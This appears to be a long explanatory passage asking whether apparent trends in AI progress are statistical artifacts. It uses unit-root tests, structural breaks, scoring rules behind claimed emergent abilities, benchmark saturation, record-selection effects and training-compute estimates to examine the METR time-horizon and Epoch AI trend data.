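# Are apparent trends and cycles in AI progress statistical artifacts?

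## How a trend or cycle can be an artifact

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with measures such as the computation used to train a model, its scores on standard tests and the length of the tasks it can complete. Some of these measures have risen along nearly straight lines for years, and some have appeared to speed up abruptly. Histories of the field also describe a slower cycle of booms and "AI winters", when funding and interest are usually said to have collapsed. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability often extend such trends into the future, and some safety rules rely on the same extrapolation, which is sound only if the pattern comes from AI development itself. A statistical artifact is a pattern that comes instead from chance, from the way people measure, from the choice of data points or from combining unlike data.

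A well-known straight-line trend appears in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection. For each model, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a task's length to the probability that the model completes it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, beginning in 2019, and the points lie close to a rising line. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The question is whether a steady process produced that line or the points could have lined up without one.

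The chart shows a time series, a quantity with a date attached to each value. Its vertical scale is logarithmic, so multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period, therefore appears as a straight line. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, y rises by 1 with each doubling, so a slope of b per month means a doubling time of 1/b months. A doubling time of seven months corresponds to about 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

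### Four sources of artifact

Chance can produce an apparent trend because random steps that add up often wander a long way in one direction. It can also produce apparent turning points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many tests into one scale of ability, includes a method for detecting accelerations and reports that the method raised many false alarms on synthetic data.

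The way a test is scored can also produce an artifact. If a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, scores may jump suddenly while accuracy on each step improves smoothly.

The choice of which models to plot can affect the apparent trend. When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, it skipped some models that had been far from the best at their release, reasoning that they were unlikely to change the trend.

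The same revision shows how mixing series can create an artifact. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models' estimated horizons shifted, mainly because of the changes to the tasks and random noise in the runs. A chart that joined old estimates to new ones could therefore show a jump even if no model had improved.

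An analyst can check for most of these artifacts directly by changing the scale, restoring omitted points or plotting the component series separately. Checking for chance is harder because it requires a model of the patterns chance alone would produce.

### Two models of a rising series

Statisticians have two standard descriptions of a series that rises unevenly. The values of a trend-stationary series scatter around a fixed line:

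y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

Here a is the starting level, b is the rise per period and e(t) is a random disturbance, or shock, that averages zero. In a random walk with drift, each value builds on the one before it:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of the costs of 53 technologies, write out both models with y as the logarithm of cost. Without noise, the two are the same straight line. With noise, repeated substitution turns the random walk into

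y(t) = y(0) + bt + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

A trend-stationary value thus contains only the current shock, while a random-walk value contains the sum of all shocks so far. In other trend-stationary series, shocks can last several periods, but they eventually fade. A series whose shocks never fade is said to have a unit root, a term explained with the test below.

The table below shows the results of applying the same shocks to both equations, with a = 0 and b = 1. The values can be read as doublings of a time horizon that starts at one minute.

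| Period | Shock | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | +2.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 | +0.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |

The columns are indistinguishable by eye up to period 4. In period 5, a large shock makes both series jump. The trend-stationary series then returns to its trend line, while the random walk permanently keeps the two extra doublings. By period 8, the horizon is about four and a half hours in the trend-stationary series and about seventeen hours in the random walk.

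Real AI series probably contain both behaviours. A lucky evaluation run raises one measurement but doesn't affect the next model. A better training method has a lasting effect because everyone who knows it can keep using it.

Many AI charts are also frontier series, which record the best result so far at each date and so can never fall. If the trend-stationary column is converted to a running record, its last four values become 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 8.1. A single stray measurement then makes steady growth look like a leap followed by a plateau.

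### Fitting a line to a random walk

Analysts usually establish a trend by regressing the series on time, which means finding the straight line with the smallest total squared error. They then check R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and the t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error. A large t-statistic normally indicates that the slope is not due to chance, but this assumes that the errors around the line are independent. In a random walk they are far from independent, because when one value is above the line, the next probably is too.

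*Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1984) examines what happens when a random walk with no drift, which has no trend, is regressed on time. The R² is around 0.44 whatever the length of the series. Conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, a standard correction for correlated errors, removes only part of the bias.

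False trends appear more often in longer records. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), a review of this literature, reports that the t-statistic in such regressions generally grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a long enough series will practically always show a statistically significant trend. *Spurious OLS Estimators of Detrending Method by Adding a Linear Trend* (2020) fitted lines to 100 simulated random walks without drift, each a million points long. All 100 slopes were statistically significant, and the R² averaged 0.45, with a maximum of 0.97.

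A significant slope in an AI chart is therefore weak evidence by itself whenever the series might be a random walk. A close fit is somewhat better evidence. If the highest R² among a hundred driftless random walks was 0.97, a walk without drift is an unlikely explanation for points that lie very close to their trend line. A random walk *with* drift is still a good explanation, because steady drift pushes the R² towards 1.

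*Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) found that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves an apparent cycle with a period of about 0.83 of the length of the record. Two unrelated random walks can also appear closely related, a problem called spurious regression.

### The Dickey–Fuller test

In the 1970s the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller devised a test for choosing between the two models. It starts from an equation that covers both:

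y(t) = c + dt + φy(t−1) + e(t)

The coefficient φ measures how much of the previous value carries over into the present one. When φ equals 1, shocks last for ever, and this is the "unit" in "unit root". When φ lies between 0 and 1, a smaller part of each shock survives with every period. Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides gives

Δy(t) = c + dt + γy(t−1) + e(t)

where Δy(t) is the change since the last period and γ = φ − 1. A unit root now means γ = 0: the size of the next change does not depend on how high the series stands. If the series is trend-stationary, γ is negative, because a series that has strayed above its line tends to come back. The table shows this pull at period 6, where the trend-stationary series falls by 1.1 instead of rising by 1.

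The analyst estimates γ by least squares, divides the estimate by its standard error, and compares this ratio with special critical values, because the ordinary tables do not hold for a random walk. The unit root is the null hypothesis, which the analyst rejects only if the ratio is more negative than the critical value. Most software runs an "augmented" version of the test, which adds a few past changes to the right-hand side to absorb short-term correlation.

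*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) reports a typical unit-root test result for the level of the index, a statistic of −1.37 against a 5% critical value of −2.86. The p-value was 0.596, which means that a series with a unit root would give a statistic at least that low about 60% of the time. The test therefore provides no evidence against a unit root, but it provides little evidence for one either, because a test may fail to reject a unit root simply for lack of data.

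A test's power is its ability to reject a false hypothesis, and here it can be very low. The Dickey–Fuller test, applied to the table above with a constant and a trend but no past changes, gives −2.45 for the trend-stationary series and −1.91 for the random walk. With a trend term, the 5% critical value is about −3.4 for long series and further from zero for short ones. The test therefore fails to reject a unit root in either column, even though the trend-stationary series has none by construction. The estimates of γ are also poor, with an estimate of −0.82 for the random walk, whose true value is 0.

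An AI series of about 15 points is not much better than one of eight steps. Fifteen points yield fourteen changes, and including one past change in the regression removes another row. That leaves thirteen rows from which to estimate four coefficients. If the series returns to its trend line slowly, the record may also be too short to show it. With φ = 0.9, half of a shock remains after six or seven periods, so fifteen points cover little more than two half-lives. *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021) treats the ability to distinguish unit roots from near-unit roots as the measure of a good test.

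An analyst testing for a unit root has to decide whether to include a trend term. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites Elder and Kennedy's explanation that if the data have a trend and the analyst leaves the term out, the regression can capture the rise only by estimating a unit root with drift. Including an unnecessary term makes the estimates less precise and reduces the test's power. AI series clearly rise, so the analyst has to include the term and accept some loss of precision and power.

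Uneven spacing is also a problem, because the equation assumes equal steps and AI developers do not release models on a regular schedule. Over a five-month gap, a random walk accumulates five times the drift and five times the shock variance of a single month, and any pull towards the line has five months to act. The regression still treats the gap as one step. Interpolating monthly values would make the spacing equal, but it would add points that nobody measured.

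Farmer and Lafond had the same shortage of data. Their series often had only 15 or 20 points, and they judged most of them "much too short" for unit-root tests to be effective, so they pooled the technologies and compared forecasts instead. The random walk with drift gave better forecasts than several alternatives, and the results were consistent with a unit root. This approach seems more promising for AI data than testing one short series, although it requires many series that we can reasonably treat as behaving alike.

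### How one break can pass for a unit root

Economists have argued over this choice of model for decades, with far longer records. Nelson and Plosser (1982) started the dispute with *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. According to Campbell and Perron (1991), they ran unit-root tests on 14 series and concluded that many important US economic series had a unit root. This matters because some of the output lost in a recession is permanent if output has a unit root, whereas trend-stationary output eventually returns to its old path.

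*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that a different process could have produced the same test results. If a series returns to a trend line, but the line changes once in level or slope, standard tests cannot reject a unit root, even with unlimited data. Perron derived tests that allow for one such break and applied them to Nelson and Plosser's data, with a drop in level at the crash of 1929, and to quarterly postwar output, with a change in slope after 1973. The new tests rejected the unit root for most of the series at a high level of confidence.

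Every value in the table's random-walk column lies within 0.2 of a line that rises by 1 per period and shifts upward by 2 at period 5. The values are therefore equally consistent with a random walk that received one large shock and with a trend-stationary series that had one level shift, a one-off jump after which the old slope continues. If the analyst fits a single unbroken line, the values stay on one side of it for long stretches, which hides their tendency to return to the true, broken line.

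A weakness of Perron's approach is that he took the dates of the breaks as given. Zivot and Andrews objected in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock* that someone who picks the date after looking at the data has in effect searched for the break that fits best, so the critical values need to allow for that search. The objection applies equally to anyone who notices a bend in 2024 on a chart of AI progress and then tests for a break in that year.

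Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, reexamined Nelson and Plosser's evidence using small-sample critical values and found that the two models describe many of the series very differently. The choice between them therefore matters even where the data do not settle it. Ventosa-Santaulària's 2009 review still described the debate as open, but noted a broad consensus that most macroeconomic series contain some kind of trend.

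### Unit-root tests on AI data

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a unit-root test on benchmark scores, training compute or time horizons. The closest case is *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026), which tested the logarithms of yearly patent counts from 1980 to 2018 by field of technology. It used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test and the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is stationarity rather than a unit root. It concluded that the series are non-stationary but their yearly changes are stationary. The record for one field, construction, was too short to test.

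There are two reasons not to apply this result to AI capabilities. First, patents measure filing activity, which depends on law, money and national policy as well as on technical progress. Second, Guidetti and colleagues then looked for structural breaks and found that those for AI patents clustered around 2010 and 2011. Perron argued that a series with such a break can easily be mistaken for one with a unit root, so these breaks make the unit-root finding less secure.

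*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also applies the test, but to individual training runs, in which a program improves by trial and error during one experiment. Its results are therefore not evidence about progress from year to year. The published dispute over METR's series has been about the shape of the curve, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data are compatible with several shapes.

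### A unit root does not make growth unreal

If a longer record did show that time horizons or training compute have a unit root, it would not follow that their growth is an illusion. A unit root describes what happens to shocks. Whether the series grows depends on the drift, b, and one can estimate the drift of a random walk directly, as the average change per period. In the random-walk column of the table the average change is 1.25 with a standard error of 0.26, almost five standard errors above zero, even though the Dickey–Fuller test could not reject a unit root. (On a frontier series this check is too lenient, because no change can be negative and even pure noise sets new records from time to time. Such records do become rarer as the series goes on, however, which steady growth would not.)

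*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) reports tests on income per head in a set of developed countries and finds no strong evidence against a unit root in any of them except Switzerland, so it treats the series as random walks with drift. These countries have still become richer, which shows that a series modelled this way can reflect real growth.

Farmer and Lafond's energy prices show that series one might describe with the same kind of model can have very different drifts. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, which is consistent with a random walk with no drift. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond model that fall as a random walk too, with permanent shocks, and use the model to estimate a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

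## Leaps and plateaus on benchmarks

Unit-root tests take the values on a chart as given. That is a large assumption for benchmark scores, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the rule helps to shape the curve. Scores often start near the bottom, rise steeply and then plateau near the top, and steady improvement can produce this whole pattern.

### Emergent abilities

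The best-known claim about leaps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. The paper plots scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

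These leaps appear when performance is plotted against scale rather than time. But developers have trained ever larger models, so a leap on one axis tends to appear on the other.

A model's failure on a task was also a poor guide to whether a larger model would fail. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

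Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule had created many of these leaps. If an answer needs ten correct steps and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
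| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the right-hand column barely moves and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per step would more likely than not score zero and so appear to lack the ability.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' version, the steps are tokens, the word fragments or digits that a language model produces one at a time. They assume that the model's loss per token falls smoothly as a power of its size N, given by (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of a correct token is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α). An answer of k tokens is fully correct with probability about pᵏ, but the expected number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − p), which changes much more gradually.

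They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, and the same outputs were scored in two ways. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits leapt as the models got larger. When the score was the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, every model scored better than chance even on exact answers.

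Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share would be weaker evidence of a scoring effect if those two rules were the most common, although BIG-Bench often scored a task in several ways. A few leaps would probably appear by chance, because there were so many combinations to search. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (their paper's figure is about a million).

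In their last experiment, the researchers deliberately produced apparent leaps by changing how they scored neural networks. Networks that classified single handwritten characters improved smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the skill suddenly as it got larger.

### Which leaps the scoring explains

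Some published leaps fit the compounding explanation closely. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, cite results on three-digit addition: 1% correct for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of size over the first interval and 19 over the second, which looks like an acceleration. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots give an accuracy per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of 19 points per doubling followed by 13. The leap disappears, and progress per digit even slows. (Real errors are not independent, because a mistaken carry spoils the next digit too.)

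Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that compounding cannot explain leaps on questions that need only one choice. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those leaps to multiple-choice scoring, which gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. That probability can therefore rise for a long time before the score changes. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, its leaps disappeared. But Du and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments the survey describes, still found jumps when they used the Brier score on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam.

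Berti and colleagues think the mirage explanation claims too much. They argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because 2724 is only one token away from the correct 9724. This is a fair complaint about the metric, but it does not show that the underlying skill jumped. They also cite a leap in French–English translation as evidence that jumps also appear on continuous metrics. That example is weaker than it looks because the metric was BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

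The better evidence for real leaps comes from controlled training experiments. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The transition at that share also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure, so a pass-or-fail scoring rule cannot have produced it.

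Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that luck in training also matters. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into a successful group and a failed one, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. A chart with one run per size can therefore show either a leap or a gentle slope, depending on which runs succeeded.

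Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is weaker evidence against leaps than the large samples make it seem, because pooling model families that leap at different sizes would produce a smooth curve.

Scoring explains many of the early examples, especially those with long exact answers, but probably not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a higher standard, counting an ability as emergent only if the network has reorganised internally in a way that explains it. That may be the right test of emergence, but rescoring the same outputs is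 enough to find out whether a scoring rule created a leap.

A leap that comes from the scoring method can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the rise from 11% to 90% is the change that matters to the user.

### Why scores level off

A score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising at a constant rate. Its rise is usually described by the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. If ability rises by one unit a year from three units below the difficulty to three above, the yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, although ability rises steadily throughout. The same small improvement in ability adds about a fifth as many points at 95% as at 50%.

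Three common defects distort the curve further:

- **Guessing.** On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A score of 40% then means that it can really answer about 20% of the questions and guesses the rest.
- **Faulty questions.** If 8% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 92%, and progress seems to stop there.
- **Leaked questions.** If a model has memorised a fifth of the test, a true score of 50% becomes 60%, but a true score of 90% becomes only 92%. A leak can therefore create a jump for a weak model and then flatten what follows.

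Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. The index was at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

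That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. A standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n, but they replace n with √n, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the top five scores on such a test run from 92% down to 90%, the index is 0.78. With the full 10,000, the gap would be about five standard errors and the index practically zero. They report that switching to the full n leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same saturation class, out of five. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, which is partly built into the formula.

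Other results are suggestive at best. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

The index also cannot show whether progress has slowed, because it measures how close the leading models are to one another at one moment. It would be the same if five companies were all improving quickly at the same pace or not improving at all.

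### How records rise without progress

A frontier series, which tracks the best score so far, can rise just because more models have been tested, even when models are not improving. Suppose every new model's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The expected best score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after 10 draws, 2.5 after 100, and 3.2 after 1,000.

If models are equally good, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a record. For a thousand models, these chances add up to between seven and eight records on average, counting the first model's, and each would look like a new state of the art.

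If the variation behind the rise is measurement noise, the record-holder is no better than the other models. If the models really differ, the record-holder is better, but developers have not become any better at making models.

This effect is probably small for the main capability scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, and gives 0.05 units as an example of the noise in its simulations. With that much noise, going from 10 models to 1,000 would raise the record by about 0.09 units, or two months of progress. The effect matters more on a single small benchmark, where the noise is large and the yearly gains may be modest. It can also arise before anyone draws a frontier, because when a model has several scores on the same benchmark from different test settings, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* keeps the highest,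 which favours models tested more often.

Records also violate the assumptions of ordinary trend tests. Errors are not independent, because a lucky result remains the record until a better one replaces it, and they are skewed, because results below the record are left out. The next expected rise also shrinks as the record gets higher, which can make the Dickey–Fuller test wrongly indicate that the series reverts to a trend line. Analysts can avoid these problems by fitting the trend to all models, or by simulating records without progress and checking whether the real series rises faster.

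### Stitching benchmarks together

Because each benchmark is informative only between its floor and its ceiling, a long record of progress has to combine many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method adapts item response models, which estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the original equation:

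score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

To see how the stitching works, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it one unit below. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which puts it level with that benchmark's difficulty and so one unit above A, even though B never took the easy one.

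The real calculation finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers had to fix a zero and a unit, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty or stretching the scale changes no predicted score. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both anchors are arbitrary, so an ECI of 150 does not mean twice the capability of 75.

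The equation describes each model with a single number. This works fairly well, but Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude models' numbers relative to those of other models.

It also assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%. If a model can score 25% by guessing, the equation with a slope of 1 would place that model 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, a gap equal to two years of frontier progress. The model's true capability could be any distance below. Leaked questions break another assumption, that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for a related problem by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report results on with those they don't. Estimated capabilities were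 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether the units are equal

A more basic criticism is that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. On a scale with equal intervals, each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra metre adds the same length. Without equal intervals, we can say that one model is better than another, but not that progress is linear, exponential or slowing down.

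The ECI equation illustrates the problem. Define a new capability scale K = eᶜ, and rewrite the equation as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(ln K_m − D_b))

Every predicted score stays the same. But if C rises by 0.55 a year, K grows by a factor of 1.73 a year. The same test results show linear progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other, and we can't tell from benchmark scores which is right.

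The usual reason to prefer C is that it gives every benchmark the same simple S-curve, only shifted and stretched. That shared shape is a convention, and there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all follow it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine little more than the order of the models. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the spacing on the scale partly reflects their choices.

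Even when a measure has natural units, equal steps on it need not be equal gains in capability. METR's time horizon is in minutes of human work, but if minutes measured capability directly, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined. Halving a model's error in predicting text need not make the model twice as capable. A given gap in Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head contests, always means the same odds of winning, but those odds are different from skill at the work itself.

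Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its own index, the ECI, as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It accepts that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI points. But impressiveness is a human judgement that the scores do not measure.

One reply is that a scale can be useful without equal intervals if it predicts something. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. This is evidence that the scale carries information, but both quantities rise over time, so some of the fit could be spurious regression. Choosing the test models at random does not remove that problem. Fitting the line to earlier models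 and testing it on later ones would be a harder test.

Even perfect prediction would not establish equal intervals, because K predicts the time horizon exactly as well as C once the formula is adjusted. The choice of scale does matter for extrapolation. A straight line in C and a straight line in K give different dates for the first model to score 50% on a given benchmark, and we can check those dates. "Progress is linear in C" then means, in practice, that straight lines on this scale have forecast well. There is little evidence on this so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

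## The growth of training compute

Training compute, unlike capability, has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, so a doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Analysts have still published different doubling times since 2018, including 3.4 months, about 10 months and 5.2 months, mostly because they counted different models.

### Estimating compute that nobody disclosed

Developers rarely publish the number of operations used in training, so analysts estimate it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes two methods. The first is to count the operations needed to process a training example, triple them to allow for the backward pass that adjusts the model, and multiply by the number of examples processed. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reach, which OpenAI usually assumed to be a third.

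AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained for five to six days on two chips. The second method gives 2 × (1.58 × 10¹² operations per second) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The first method gives nearly the same answer.

Most estimates are rougher. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two or three. For Google's translation system, it multiplied its estimate by about 32, which was its guess at the effect of the production version's much larger dataset. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected most of their own estimates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to be accurate within a factor of about two.

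Errors can be larger when a company discloses almost nothing. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov revised a guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models after the company released new information. Nesov halved the estimated amount of hardware and assumed a number format in which each chip does half as many operations per second, which together reduced the estimate by a factor of four. The effect of number format is a weakness in the unit itself, because OpenAI counted every operation equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a switch to less precise arithmetic raises the count without any extra chips.

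Errors of this size have little effect on growth estimates over a long record. Suppose an analyst underestimates the first model's training compute by half and overestimates the last model's by a factor of two. Over six years, true growth of 5 times a year would look like 6.3 times. Over two years it would look like 10 times, so a short record cannot support claims about a recent change of pace.

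### Three published trends

OpenAI selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI later extended the record back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

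Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems and divided the record into three eras, the last two of which overlap:

| Era | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

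Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has the latest estimate. Among language models that rank in the top five by compute, training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, or a doubling every 6 to 4.6 months. The database behind Epoch AI's work, *Data on AI Models*, held over 3,000 models in September 2025.

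### Which models count

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted the trend in several ways. It classed a model as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use in a product. It classed a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The table gives the growth rates and the doubling times they imply.

| Models counted | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
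|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3× | 5.0 |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo versions | from 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 |
| Frontier models, with them | from 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 |

The rate of 9.5 probably reflects language models catching up with the rest of the field. They started small, reached the field's frontier around 2020, when OpenAI launched GPT-3, and then grew more slowly. An analyst who looked only at OpenAI's five flagship GPT models would estimate growth of 10.9 times a year, with an interval from 4 to 63.

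Two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, account for the gap between 4.2 and 3.3. They used most of their compute to simulate games, and including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because they are not typical of modern machine learning. That is a reasonable argument, but removing points because they distort a trend also makes the trend look more regular than it was.

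The size of the frontier group matters much less. For any group from the top 5 to the top 20, growth since 2010 was between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

Choosing models by their compute can still exaggerate growth, just as testing more models raises benchmark records. Suppose that the compute of models released at the same time has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the field grew from 10 models to 1,000, the expected compute of the largest model would rise by 1.7 standard deviations, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude, even if the typical model used no more compute than before. Frontier compute grew by more than 10 orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2024, so selection could explain some of the growth but not most of it.

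### How the eras got their boundaries

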